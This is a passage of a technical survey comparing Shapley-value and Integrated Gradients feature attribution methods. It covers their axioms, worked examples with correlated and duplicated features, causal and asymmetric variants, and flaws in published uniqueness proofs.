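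Merrick and Taly likewise set the conditional version aside. They prove that an unused feature gets zero under any reference distribution that doesn't depend on which features are present. But they want users to choose references that suit the question being asked, rather than automatically adopt the marginal version. For example, to explain why an essay received a B+, a user would compare it with essays that received an A−, not with all essays. In a model trained on Lending Club loans, the credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio of one rejected applicant each get an attribution of 0.00 relative to all applications, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 relative to the accepted ones.

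In their 2020 paper, Chen and colleagues defend the conditional version by arguing that credit for unused features violates none of the original Shapley axioms, only a new one that Sundararajan and Najmi proposed. They say the choice of v depends on the purpose, with marginal values for explaining a particular model and conditional values for learning about the data. They are right about the original axioms, as the y² example confirms, but whether an axiom is new doesn't settle whether users should want it. The word "new" is also less fair, because Sundararajan and Najmi took most of their axioms from the older literature on cost sharing, and the same requirement on f already appears among the 2017 axioms for Integrated Gradients.

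Another view is that a Shapley explanation is incomplete until someone states the value function v and justifies it. Pliatsika states this view most explicitly in *We need to explain our explanations*. She treats the model, the quantity to explain, the reference data, the list of players and the rule for filling in absent features as parameters, and argues that each setting of them gives the answer to a different question about the same prediction.

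Completeness guarantees some of the disagreement, because if two explanations of one prediction use different reference data, their totals must differ by the difference between the two average predictions. The attributions for a B+ student can change sign when the comparison group changes from students who failed to students who got an A+. Pliatsika proposes that every explanation come with a card that lists the settings and the reason for them.

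### What the text supports

Sundararajan and Najmi's paper ends by recommending a Shapley explanation, so it doesn't support the view that Shapley explanations as such are unsound. Kumar and colleagues may still be right to hold that view, but they need other grounds for it.

The claim that only the conditional version is at fault fits the text better, though not exactly. Conditional values violate dummy and demand monotonicity, while the other two versions satisfy both. But Sundararajan and Najmi also fault marginal values on symmetry and strong monotonicity. They recommend a single baseline, with marginal values as an alternative where a baseline is hard to choose. A reader who accepts Janzing and colleagues' reply on symmetry can reasonably drop that objection, but would then hold Janzing and colleagues' position, not Sundararajan and Najmi's.

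The paper does establish that the axioms don't justify an attribution until someone has justified v. Sundararajan and Najmi write that earlier axiomatizations "do not cover the choice of function input to the Shapley value". This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' observation that no original axiom fails, a point also conceded in the footnote on prior axiomatizations. The two camps agree about the mathematics but differ over whether a demand on f, such as the dummy axiom, should constrain the choice of v, which no theorem about v can settle.

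The wording of the abstracts has probably encouraged stronger readings. In the preprint of February 2020, Sundararajan and Najmi wrote that the differing results make the uniqueness result "meaningless". In the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July, they changed this to "inapplicable". The later word is better, since nothing in the paper casts doubt on Shapley's theorem, but it is still slightly too strong, because the theorem applies to each row of the hiring table separately.

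## Unused features, correlated data and unrealistic inputs

The dispute between conditional and marginal Shapley values is hard to settle because no attribution method can both satisfy the dummy axiom and ignore how the model behaves on inputs that never occur. An example with two coins shows this conflict.

### A conflict in three lines

Let x₁ and x₂ be fair coin flips that always agree, so the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), in equal numbers. The models f = x₁ and g = x₂ both output 1 at the input (1, 1), and both average 1/2 over the data. Suppose an attribution method satisfies the dummy axiom, completeness, and agreement on real data, which means that two models with the same output on every input that can occur get the same attributions.

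1. By the dummy axiom, x₂ gets 0 in f and x₁ gets 0 in g.
2. Since f and g never differ on real data, each coin gets the same number in both models. Both coins therefore get 0 in both.
3. By completeness, the two numbers must add up to 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, which they don't.

The argument doesn't rely on value functions, symmetry or linearity, so it also applies to Integrated Gradients. With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0) for f and (0, 1) for g, so it fails agreement.

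The first two steps force every attribution to zero without using completeness. Dropping completeness would therefore leave an explanation that gives neither coin any credit, even though the model copies one of them. So the choice is between the dummy axiom and agreement on real data.

Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) published essentially this argument in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*. Their proof also uses two duplicate features and two models that each rely on a different one. Their version of agreement requires a model that predicts the target perfectly to have the same importance scores as the data themselves, so two perfect models must have equal scores. Instead of completeness, they use triviality, which requires any group of features with non-zero value to contain at least one feature with a non-zero score. They conclude that the conditions can all hold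 only if every group of features has zero value.

They present the dummy axiom and triviality as properties of SHAP, but SHAP does not always satisfy either. Conditional Shapley values, the version Lundberg and Lee define, violate the dummy axiom. Triviality can also fail. If each of two features is worth 1 alone and the pair is worth 0, each adds 1 when it comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes second, so both have a Shapley value of 0. Neither point affects the conflict, because the coin argument needs only completeness.

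Harel and colleagues defend agreement on real data by arguing that people use models to learn about the world. If a data set lists height in both centimetres and inches, a model may use only one column, but in the world both are equally important. Agreement is also unavoidable for anyone who has the data and the predictions but can't run the model, because they can't tell f from g. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes a method for this situation and concedes that attribution faithful to the model is "simply unavailable" there.

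On the other hand, f and g are different programs. If a data-entry error turns x₂ into 0, g's output drops to 0 while f's stays at 1. Whoever maintains the model needs to know which one is running. Harel and colleagues make the same point with ordinary regression. When two columns are identical, a lasso puts all the weight on one, while ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients without setting them to zero, splits it equally.

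The strict conflict arises only when features are perfectly redundant. If the coins agreed only 90% of the time, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) would occur, so f and g would differ on real data and agreement would not constrain their attributions. The conditional attributions, however, change gradually as the coins agree less often. If the coins agree with probability a, the share of the unused x₂ in f at (1, 1) is (a − 1/2)/2. This share is 1/4 for coins that always agree, as in Janzing and colleagues' example, 0.2 for coins that agree 90% of the time, and 0 for independent coins.

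### Credit that comes from estimation

Conditional values satisfy agreement because v(S) averages the model's output only over cases that occur. In principle, an unused feature therefore gets credit only if it carries information about the features the model uses. But when data are sparse, estimates can give it credit even without such information, and this can happen without exact matching. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*. The model is f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with a third, unused feature. All three features are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the input is (3, −3, 10). No other row has a third feature near 10, so an estimate of v({3}) is close to the full prediction of 60, while v({1}) is about 30.

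More data helps only some estimators. When Yeh and colleagues sampled from an estimated density, the credit for x₃ fell to near zero once they had more than 10,000 rows. A common alternative is to train a second model that predicts the output from partial inputs. With 100,000 rows, this still gave x₃ more credit than the two features in use received on average. Yeh and colleagues prove that, on a finite data set, the second model that minimises the usual squared error is identical to exact matching, so a bigger network won't fix the problem. They acknowledge that strong regularisation can keep the second model away from that solution, and an input ten standard deviations from the mean is a hard case.

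### Outputs on inputs that never occur

Marginal Shapley values satisfy the dummy axiom, so they must violate agreement. If two models give the same output on every input that can occur, they have the same conditional value functions and therefore the same conditional Shapley values. The marginal v(S) instead averages the model's outputs on hybrid inputs, which take the features in S from the explained input and the rest from another row. If features depend on each other, some hybrids have probability zero. Neither the data nor the accuracy tests constrain the model's output on these hybrids, but those outputs have the same weight in the average as the others.

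The coins show how large the effect can be. Take any model that outputs 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), and write c for its output at (1, 0) and d for its output at (0, 1). Its marginal attributions at (1, 1) are

φ₁ = (1 + c − d)/4 and φ₂ = (1 − c + d)/4.

For f, c is 1 and d is 0, so the attributions are 1/2 and 0. Changing c to 5 makes them 3/2 and −1 without changing any prediction on real data. Any two numbers that add up to 1/2 are the marginal explanation of some model with the same predictions on real data. Baseline Shapley values have the same weakness. With the baseline (0, 0), the only difference in the calculation is that the divisor is 2 instead of 4.

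Hybrids built from real data are often impossible. Kumar and colleagues point to engineered features, such as a column that is the product of two others. A hybrid that takes the product from another row will almost certainly break that relation. In census data, a hybrid can combine "never married" with "husband". Kumar and colleagues also cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on Kernel SHAP's hybrids, so the explanations made the models look fair.

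Janzing and colleagues could answer that marginal values are supposed to describe the program, and the output at (1, 0) is a fact about the program. They would be right, which is a good reason for a developer to use these values. It is less reassuring for an outside auditor, because the developer can choose such outputs freely without losing accuracy.

### Adding a copy of a feature

Kumar and colleagues showed that redundant columns also change conditional values. Let A and B be independent fair coins, let the model be A·B, and let the input to explain be (1, 1). With no redundant column, v(∅) = 1/4, v({A}) = v({B}) = 1/2 and v({A, B}) = 1. A adds 1/4 if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 3/8, and B's is the same.

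Now add a column C that always equals B. A comes first in only a third of the orderings. In the other two thirds, B or C is already known and A adds 1/2. Its share is now

(1/3)·(1/4) + (2/3)·(1/2) = 5/12,

while B and C get 1/6 each. Together the two identical columns get 1/3, less than the 3/8 that B got alone.

In the lender's data, copying the repayment record had the opposite effect and lowered income's share. Copying a feature makes the other features more likely to come after at least one copy in a random ordering. This raises A's share because A adds more once B is known, but it lowered income's share because income adds nothing once the record is known. With k identical columns in place of B, A's share is (1/4 + k/2)/(k + 1), which is about 0.48 for ten columns and approaches 1/2 as k grows. Whoever prepares the data can therefore raise A's share by nearly a third without changing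 the model.

Marginal values avoid this only if the model ignores the copy. For A·B they remain 3/8, 3/8 and 0. But a model trained on all three columns might compute A·B·C, which gives the same output on all real data but has marginal values of 1/3, 5/24 and 5/24. The explanation depends on how training happened to use the redundant columns.

If a score gives up completeness, it can stay the same when a copy of a feature is added. Harel and colleagues discuss marginal contribution feature importance (MCI), which gives each feature the largest amount it adds to any group. With the conditional v above, A and B each score 1/2 whether or not C is present, and C also scores 1/2, so the scores no longer divide up a total. Harel and colleagues also prove that the MCI scores for a whole data set can't in general be averages of the scores for single cases, because a maximum is not linear.

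### Three proposed replacements

Researchers have tried three main ways to improve on both versions. Asymmetric Shapley values use the conditional v but average only over orderings that put causes before their effects. Causal Shapley values keep all orderings and replace the condition "given that the features in S have these values" with "if someone set the features in S to these values". The joint baseline method multiplies each model output by the probability of the input. The table shows each method's results for the two coin models at (1, 1).

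| Method | Shares in f = x₁ | Shares in g = x₂ | Dummy | Agreement on real data | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1/2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conditional | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Asymmetric, x₁ causes x₂ | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Causal, x₁ causes x₂ | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 | No | No | Yes |
| Causal, hidden common cause | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1/2 | Yes | No | Yes |
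| Joint baseline, b = (0, 0) | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 | No | Yes | No |

### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, object to the symmetry axiom. If two features carry the same information and one causes the other, a user may want to give the cause all the credit. They replace the average over orderings with a weighted one. The usual choice gives equal weight to every ordering in which known causes precede their effects, and none to the rest. Putting effects first instead shifts credit towards immediate causes. The method needs only partial causal knowledge, since features without a known causal relation can come in any order.

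The resulting values satisfy completeness, linearity and the null-player axiom, all stated for v. Frye and colleagues write that only their family of methods satisfies these axioms, but this is true only if another condition excludes negative weights. For example, a rule that gives one ordering of two features a weight of 2 and the reverse ordering a weight of −1 also satisfies all three.

The coin argument doesn't use symmetry, so dropping that axiom can't remove the conflict. Dropping it can even make the violation of the dummy axiom larger. If x₂ causes x₁, then x₂ comes first and gets the whole 1/2 in f, even though f ignores it.

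Whether that is a fault depends on the question. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Averaged over the data, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, equivalent to about 3% of the model's accuracy. Sex helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model uses. The result helps someone studying discrimination, but it doesn't measure how much the model relies on the sex column.

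Using the causal order also corrects less of the effect of duplicate columns than Kumar and colleagues suggest. They write that if C is a known effect of B, the shares of A and B will be the same as without C. C, the copy of B, does get zero, but A follows B in two of the three remaining orderings (ABC, BAC and BCA). With equal weights, A's share is still 5/12. Restoring it to 3/8, its share without C, requires weights that put A before B half of the time.

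Asymmetric Shapley values have a further weakness, even when the features are independent. The XOR of two fair coins, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, gives an example. At an input where it equals 1, whichever coin comes first adds nothing and the other adds 1/2, so averaging over both orders gives each coin 1/4. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) points out that drawing an arrow of zero strength from x₁ to x₂ makes the asymmetric shares jump to 0 and 1/2, although neither the data nor the model has changed. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers had asked for a mention of this kind of jump. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) notes, for simple examples, that asymmetric and ordinary values coincide under independence, but this doesn't extend to models with interactions, such as XOR.

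*cc-Shapley* (2026) finds another inconsistency, which depends on whether the features cause the target or the target causes the features. If X affects the target only through M, X comes before M in the causal order and gets credit for what it reveals about the target. If instead the target affects M and M affects X, as when a disease produces a symptom that leads to a test result, M comes first and X adds no further information. The correlations can be the same in both cases.

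*Beyond Shapley* (2026) is part of the work on computing asymmetric Shapley values faster. It shows that when one feature causes all the others, and those others are otherwise unrelated, computing their asymmetric values reduces to computing ordinary Shapley values for independent features.

### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues keep the symmetry axiom and change the value function to

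v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X = x on S) ],

where "do" is Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention that sets the features from outside. Janzing and colleagues apply the same expression to the program's inputs, where it reduces to the marginal value function. Heskes and colleagues apply it to the world. If the season changes, the temperature changes with it, while heating a thermometer doesn't bring on summer.

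Suppose x₁ causes x₂. Setting x₁ to 1 then makes x₂ equal 1, but setting x₂ to 1 leaves x₁ equally likely to be 0 or 1. For the model f = x₁, the unused feature x₂ therefore gets 0. For g = x₂, the unused feature x₁ gets 1/4, because changing x₁ changes x₂ and therefore the output. This violates the dummy axiom. The method also violates agreement, because the calculation for f runs the model on the impossible input (0, 1). Among the methods in the table, only this method can violate both axioms at once.

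Heskes and colleagues defend this by separating each share into two parts. The direct effect is the change in the average prediction when a feature takes its actual value and the distribution of the unknown features stays the same. The indirect effect is the change that comes from the shift in that distribution. An unused feature always has a direct effect of zero, so any credit it receives appears under the indirect effect. This separation is probably the most helpful part of the proposal for readers who might assume that the model uses every feature that receives credit, and it can also be applied to conditional values.

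Consider a model βx₂ that ignores x₁, where both features average zero and x₂ averages αx₁ for a given x₁. Four causal accounts fit the same data, and the attribution to x₁ can depend on which one is assumed. Causal values assign x₁ ½αβx₁ if x₁ causes x₂ or if each affects the other, and 0 if x₂ causes x₁ or a hidden factor causes both. In all four cases, conditional values assign it ½αβx₁ and marginal values assign it 0.

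Their practical test used a model of bicycle rentals in Washington. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for a day in October and 6,241 for a day in December, both with a temperature of about 13 degrees. Marginal values explained the two predictions almost identically, mostly by temperature. Causal values divided the credit between temperature and season, and differed between the days because 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December.

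The NeurIPS referees disagreed about how much this establishes. One called it a truly great paper. Another objected that a test on one trained model and one data set with seven features shows little, and asked why anyone should trust the causal split more than the asymmetric one. A third asked why one should intervene on the known features at all, arguing that the purpose of a value function is to simulate a model that lacks the unknown ones. This referee remained unconvinced after the rebuttal. The referee who raised the zero-strength arrow suggested that Heskes and colleagues were answering a question about the world, and Janzing and colleagues one about the algorithm. That seems right, and it means that neither value function is a correction of the other.

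The causal version requires knowledge that the data may not contain. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, requires the user to specify a partial causal order and, for each group of features without an internal order, whether a hidden common cause explains their correlation. In the coin example, whether an unused feature gets 1/4 or 0 depends on that last choice. Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* mentions a study of COVID-19 and social inequality that sensibly considered three plausible graphs. It also mentions later methods that estimate the graph from data.

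### The joint baseline value function

Yeh and colleagues wanted a value function that uses both the model and the data but can't be manipulated through rare inputs. Write p for the probability, or the density, of an input. Their joint baseline value function is

v(S) = f(x on S, b elsewhere) · p(x on S, b elsewhere).

This is the baseline value function for the model f·p. Outputs on impossible inputs count for nothing, because p is zero there.

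The proposal comes with a uniqueness theorem, whose axioms concern v itself and not the attributions. The proof needs five of them:

- v(S) depends only on how f and p behave at inputs that match x on S.
- If neither f nor p changes with a feature, adding that feature to S doesn't change v.
- v(∅) depends only on f and p at the baseline.
- v is linear in f and in p.
- v(all features) − v(∅) equals f(x)p(x) − f(b)p(b).

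The first axiom lets us replace f and p with functions that ignore the features in S and treat them as fixed at their values in x. The second implies that v(S) equals v(∅) for the new functions. The third implies that v(∅) depends only on the new functions' values at the baseline, which are the values of the original f and p at the hybrid input. So v(S) is a function of just two numbers. Linearity makes it a constant times their product, and the last axiom sets the constant to 1. This argument requires that p can be any non-negative function, because fixing some of the features leaves a function that no longer sums to one. The full list also includes symmetry and a robustness axiom, which the product satisfies.

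The theorem is correct under that reading, but its axioms assume the answer to the coin problem. The dummy condition applies only to a feature that affects neither f nor p. In the coin data, p depends on both coins, so the unused x₂ can receive credit, and gets 1/4. The attributions total 1/2, although the prediction exceeds the baseline prediction by 1.

The robustness axiom conflicts with ordinary completeness. It requires that, if |f₁ − f₂|·p is at most ε everywhere, every v(S) differ between the two models by at most Tε, for a fixed constant T. Suppose we change a model's output by C at the explained input and nowhere else. Ordinary completeness requires the total attribution to change by C, but robustness allows it to change by at most 2T·C·p(x), which is less than C if the input is rare enough. Yeh and colleagues use such a case to prove that baseline and conditional values fail the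 axiom. But the altered model makes a different prediction for the explained input, so a good explanation should change.

The method explains f·p, which can be far from what a user expects. Suppose the coins still always agree but show (1, 1) 90% of the time, and the model always outputs 1. With the baseline (0, 0), each coin gets 0.4 only because (1, 1) is more common than (0, 0), even though the model ignores both coins. For continuous features, p is a density, so recording income on a logarithmic scale would also change the features' relative shares.

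Methods that give little weight to unlikely inputs do protect against manipulation, however. Yeh and colleagues trained a network on census data to be biased by sex, then retrained it to reverse the effect of sex on unlikely inputs while keeping the same decision for over 99% of test cases. Under baseline and marginal values, sex's share of the attribution fell sharply and turned negative. It fell by more than half under their conditional estimates, and only slightly under the joint baseline method. For one of the conditional estimates, the researchers tampered with the second model that computes the explanation, so that result reflects a weakness in the software more than in the definition.

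They also compared the methods on photographs by deleting the highest-ranked pixels first and measuring the area under the resulting curve, where a smaller area means a faster drop. For the product f·p, the joint baseline method scored 0.207 and baseline Shapley values scored 0.27. For the model's output alone, baseline Shapley values did better, scoring 0.504 against 0.549 for the joint baseline method.

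## Two extensions of the Shapley value to continuous features

Fixing a single baseline avoids the dispute over correlated data, but it doesn't settle the attributions of continuous features. In Shapley's theorem, a player is either present or absent. An applicant's income can also lie anywhere between its baseline and actual values, and the theorem doesn't determine whether the model's behaviour at those intermediate values should affect the attributions. Integrated Gradients depends on that behaviour, while baseline Shapley values do not.

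### Many routes from the baseline to the input

A path method starts with a route γ(t) that leads from the baseline at t = 0 to the input at t = 1. At each moment it credits every feature with the model's slope in that feature times the speed at which the feature is moving:

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ( γ(t) ) · γᵢ′(t) dt.

These credits add up to the change in the output, so completeness holds for any route. A feature that never affects the output has a slope of zero throughout, so the dummy axiom holds too. Linearity holds because the integral is linear in f. Integrated Gradients uses the straight line. Baseline Shapley values average over n! routes, one for each ordering of the features, and each route moves one feature at a time from its baseline value to its actual value.

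Any average of path methods satisfies these three axioms, and an average that treats the features alike also satisfies symmetry in f. Janzing and colleagues noted that such an average need not be Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan and Najmi write that infinitely many methods satisfy the four axioms.

Their example is f = (x₁ + x₂)³ with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1), where the output rises from 0 to 216. Along the straight line from baseline to input, the two partial derivatives are always equal and x₁ changes five times as fast as x₂, so Integrated Gradients gives 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂. For the baseline Shapley values, raising x₁ first adds 125 and x₂ then adds 91, while raising x₂ first adds 1 and x₁ then adds 215. Averaging over the two orders gives 170 to x₁ and 46 to x₂. The mean of the two methods, which gives 175 and 41, also satisfies all four axioms.

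Both methods extend the Shapley value. Sundararajan and Najmi describe how to get from one to the other by dividing each feature's change into m equal steps, treating every step as a separate player, and applying Shapley's formula. For the cube, the attributions to the steps of x₁ sum to 180 − 10/m. This sum is 170 with one step and 179 with ten, and it approaches the Integrated Gradients value of 180 as m grows.

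Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) connect the two methods differently in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*. They put the features in random order and move them along straight lines in groups of a fixed size. Groups of one give baseline Shapley values, and a single group of all the features gives Integrated Gradients. They prove that every group size satisfies the same eight axioms, including the four above. Larger groups greatly reduce computation on images, since the pixels of even a 28 × 28-pixel image have about 10¹⁹³⁰ orderings. On three image classifiers, a sampled version did better than nine configurations of existing methods in a test that deletes the highest-ranked pixels first.

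With intermediate group sizes, though, adding a feature that the model ignores can change the other features' attributions. For f = x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), groups of two give x₁ a share of 2/3 if these are the only features. If the input also contains a third feature that the model ignores, x₁ gets 5/9, because x₁ and x₂ now move together in only a third of the orderings. The unused feature still gets zero, so no axiom fails. Baseline Shapley values give x₁ a share of 1/2 and Integrated Gradients gives it 2/3, however many unused features there are.

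How far the two methods disagree depends on how the features interact on either side of the straight line. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) uses Stokes' theorem to compare the routes. With two features, the credit of x₁ differs between two routes by the integral of ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ over the region between them. For the cube, this derivative is 6(x₁ + x₂), and its integral is 55 over the triangle below the straight line and 35 over the triangle above it. Half of the difference is 10, which is the gap between the two methods' credits for x₁, 180 and 170. For the product x₁x₂, the derivative is 1 everywhere and the triangles have the same area, so the methods agree.

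The two extensions also agree on products of more than two different features. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that only one method satisfies a short list of axioms for any sum of such products and one-feature functions. A regression with ordinary interaction terms belongs to this class, but most neural networks don't.

### Demand monotonicity against proportionality

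The axioms that separate the two methods come from economics. Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, which appeared in a journal in 1999, studied how to divide a cost among users who demand different quantities of different goods. Sundararajan and Najmi apply three of their axioms to models:

- **Affine scale invariance.** If one converts a feature to other units by rescaling and shifting it, as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and adjusts the model, input and baseline to match, the attributions stay the same.
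- **Demand monotonicity.** Conditional Shapley values can violate this one. Raising a feature must not lower its attribution if the output never falls as the feature rises.
- **Proportionality.** If the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions are proportional to the features' values.

Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies the four core axioms, affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity. If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, the only method is Integrated Gradients. No method can therefore satisfy all of these axioms. Friedman and Moulin find a stronger result: no additive method that satisfies the dummy axiom can satisfy both demand monotonicity and proportionality, even without scale invariance.

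Baseline Shapley values fail proportionality in the cube example, because the attributions of 170 and 46 have a ratio of about 3.7 to 1, while the feature values have a ratio of 5 to 1. Integrated Gradients fails demand monotonicity when the score is min(x₁, x₂), the weaker of two qualifications, with baseline (0, 0) and x₂ fixed at 1.

| x₁ | Score | Integrated Gradients: x₁, x₂ | Baseline Shapley: x₁, x₂ |
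|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The smaller feature stays smaller along the whole straight-line path, so Integrated Gradients attributes the entire score to it. When x₁ rises from 0.5 to 5, the score doubles, but the Integrated Gradients attribution of x₁ drops from 0.5 to 0. Its baseline Shapley attribution rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

The same failure occurs for a smooth model close enough to the minimum, so it does not depend on the minimum's sharp corner. The minimum min(x₁, x₂) equals x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that if one replaces ReLU with ever closer smooth approximations, the Integrated Gradients attributions approach those of the original network.

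For the input (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi's preprint gives baseline Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, which it interprets as x₁ pushing the minimum up and x₂ pushing it down. Under the preprint's own definition, both values are 1/2, because f(5, 0) and f(0, 1) are both 0. One gets 2.5 and −1.5 by taking the minimum over only the present features, which gives x₁ alone a value of 5. That is a different value function, so the preprint's interpretation doesn't apply to baseline Shapley values.

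Friedman and Moulin's remaining method, serial cost sharing, satisfies demand monotonicity but not scale invariance. It raises all features at the same speed and stops each one when it reaches its value. For the cube, this gives attributions of 212 and 4. The attributions change if someone records income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, which makes the method a poor fit for most tabular data.

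### Why each axiom selects its method

For example, a model might approve a loan, with output 1, when x₁ and x₂ are both at least 1. (Replacing the jump in output with a steep ramp would make the model differentiable.) On any path from (0, 0), the feature that reaches 1 last gets all the credit. On the straight line to (2, 3), x₁ reaches 1 halfway along and x₂ a third of the way along, so x₁ gets the credit. If x₁ rises to 4, it reaches 1 a quarter of the way along, before x₂, and its attribution falls from 1 to 0.

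Scale invariance makes this hard to avoid. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain that a path method satisfying it must use the same path for every input, rescaled to fit, so a larger x₁ passes any fixed threshold earlier. This can't change which feature comes last if the features move one at a time, and the paths on which they do are exactly the paths behind baseline Shapley values. Symmetry then requires giving every ordering of the features equal weight.

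Combined with scale invariance, proportionality covers every model that passes a weighted sum through a curve, including logistic regression, because rescaling the inputs turns a weighted sum into a plain one. Without scale invariance it would cover few models, since few simply add up inputs such as income and years in a job. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more natural for investors who all put in money. If an applicant's income adds 3 to the log-odds of approval and the repayment record adds 1, the probability of approval rises by 0.48 from a baseline of 0.5. Integrated Gradients splits this increase three to one, into 0.36 and 0.12, while baseline Shapley values give 0.35 and 0.13. People who read the coefficients of a logistic regression as the relative importance of its inputs already more or less accept proportionality.

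The axiom also fixes the attributions of models that are not of this form, because one can build them from weighted sums. For example,

x₁²x₂ = [ 4(x₁ + x₂)³ − (x₁ + 2x₂)³ − 3x₁³ + 4x₂³ ] / 6.

With the baseline at zero, proportionality and completeness give x₁ the amount x₁(x₁ + x₂)² from the first cube and x₁(x₁ + 2x₂)² from the second. The dummy axiom and completeness give x₁ all of x₁³ and none of x₂³. Combining these amounts by linearity gives x₁ two-thirds of x₁²x₂.

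The same approach works for any polynomial. In a product of powers, each feature's share of the credit is its power divided by the sum of the powers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use this rule to argue for Integrated Gradients. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2), the rule assigns 100/101 of the credit to x₁, whereas the Shapley value gives an equal split, which they call naive.

That judgement depends on how the data are recorded. If the column contains u = x₁² instead of x₁, the model x₁²x₂ becomes u·x₂, and Integrated Gradients splits the credit equally, although the applicant and the predictions are the same. Affine scale invariance doesn't prevent this, because squaring is not a change of units. Baseline Shapley values still give each feature half the credit, because they use only each feature's two end values. This is an advantage when the choice between, say, income and its logarithm is arbitrary.

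### Gaps in the uniqueness proofs

Sundararajan and Najmi's two uniqueness statements are false as printed because they omit completeness. For baseline Shapley values they list linearity, the dummy axiom, affine scale invariance, demand monotonicity and symmetry, and for Integrated Gradients they replace demand monotonicity with proportionality. A rule that gives every feature zero also satisfies every axiom on both lists. The omission was probably an oversight, since the cost-sharing theorem they quote just beforehand includes completeness, and they describe it elsewhere as part of the framing of the attribution problem.

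Their proof has a more serious gap. It first uses scale invariance to move the baseline to zero and make the input non-negative. It then writes the model as the difference of two non-decreasing functions and applies the cost-sharing theorems to each. Those theorems cover only methods whose cost shares are never negative, and nothing on the lists explicitly guarantees non-negative shares.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, give a counterexample with a single feature. The rule attributes f(b) − f(x) to that feature, which is the correct answer with the wrong sign. It satisfies linearity and scale invariance but gives a negative attribution whenever the output rises. They rule this out with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no attribution may be negative if moving features from the baseline towards the input never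 lowers the output.

The counterexample refutes the reduction to cost sharing, but it violates completeness, so requiring completeness rules it out as an alternative to either method. For Integrated Gradients on polynomial models, the calculation with x₁²x₂ shows that the axioms other than non-decreasing positivity already determine the attributions. Non-decreasing positivity matters when extending the result from polynomials to general models, where it prevents a tiny change in the model's slopes from causing a large change in the attributions.

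Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's original argument for Integrated Gradients had the same problem. In 2017 they claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance, which requires equal attributions for two networks that compute the same function. They relied on a theorem about costs that never decrease and shares that are never negative, and that theorem allows only monotone paths, along which no feature's value reverses direction.

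Lundstrom and colleagues show that the four axioms also permit methods with non-monotone paths. For f = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), consider the path through (0, 1) and (1, 1). The second leg contributes 1 to x₁'s attribution, and the third, where x₂ returns to 0, contributes −1 to x₂'s. The attributions (1, −1) add up to zero, as completeness requires, but x₂ gets −1 although its value equals its baseline. Each extra loop around the square adds 1 to x₁'s attribution and subtracts 1 from x₂'s. Completeness therefore implies Sensitivity(a) only for methods that give unchanged features zero, as methods with monotone paths do. If non-decreasing positivity is also required, the methods that remain for differentiable models are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. The paper leaves open whether every method that satisfies the original four axioms is an average of path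 methods, monotone or not.

The second half of the 2017 argument was that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn credit Lerma and Lucas with the objection that the symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Another path method can therefore satisfy the axiom by following the straight line in those cases and a different path in others. Adding scale invariance rules this out, because every path must then be a stretched copy of the path from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1), and all the features have equal values at both ends of that path.

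Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's paper, published in its final form in 2025, collects the repaired results:

| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Methods with a single monotone path | Symmetry in f, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline, for smooth (analytic) models | Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
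| All methods with a baseline, for smooth (analytic) models | The rule for products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

The first row gives little principled reason to prefer Integrated Gradients. Baseline Shapley values also satisfy symmetry and scale invariance, and are excluded only because they average over several paths. Using a single path takes less computation, but that has no bearing on which attribution is right.

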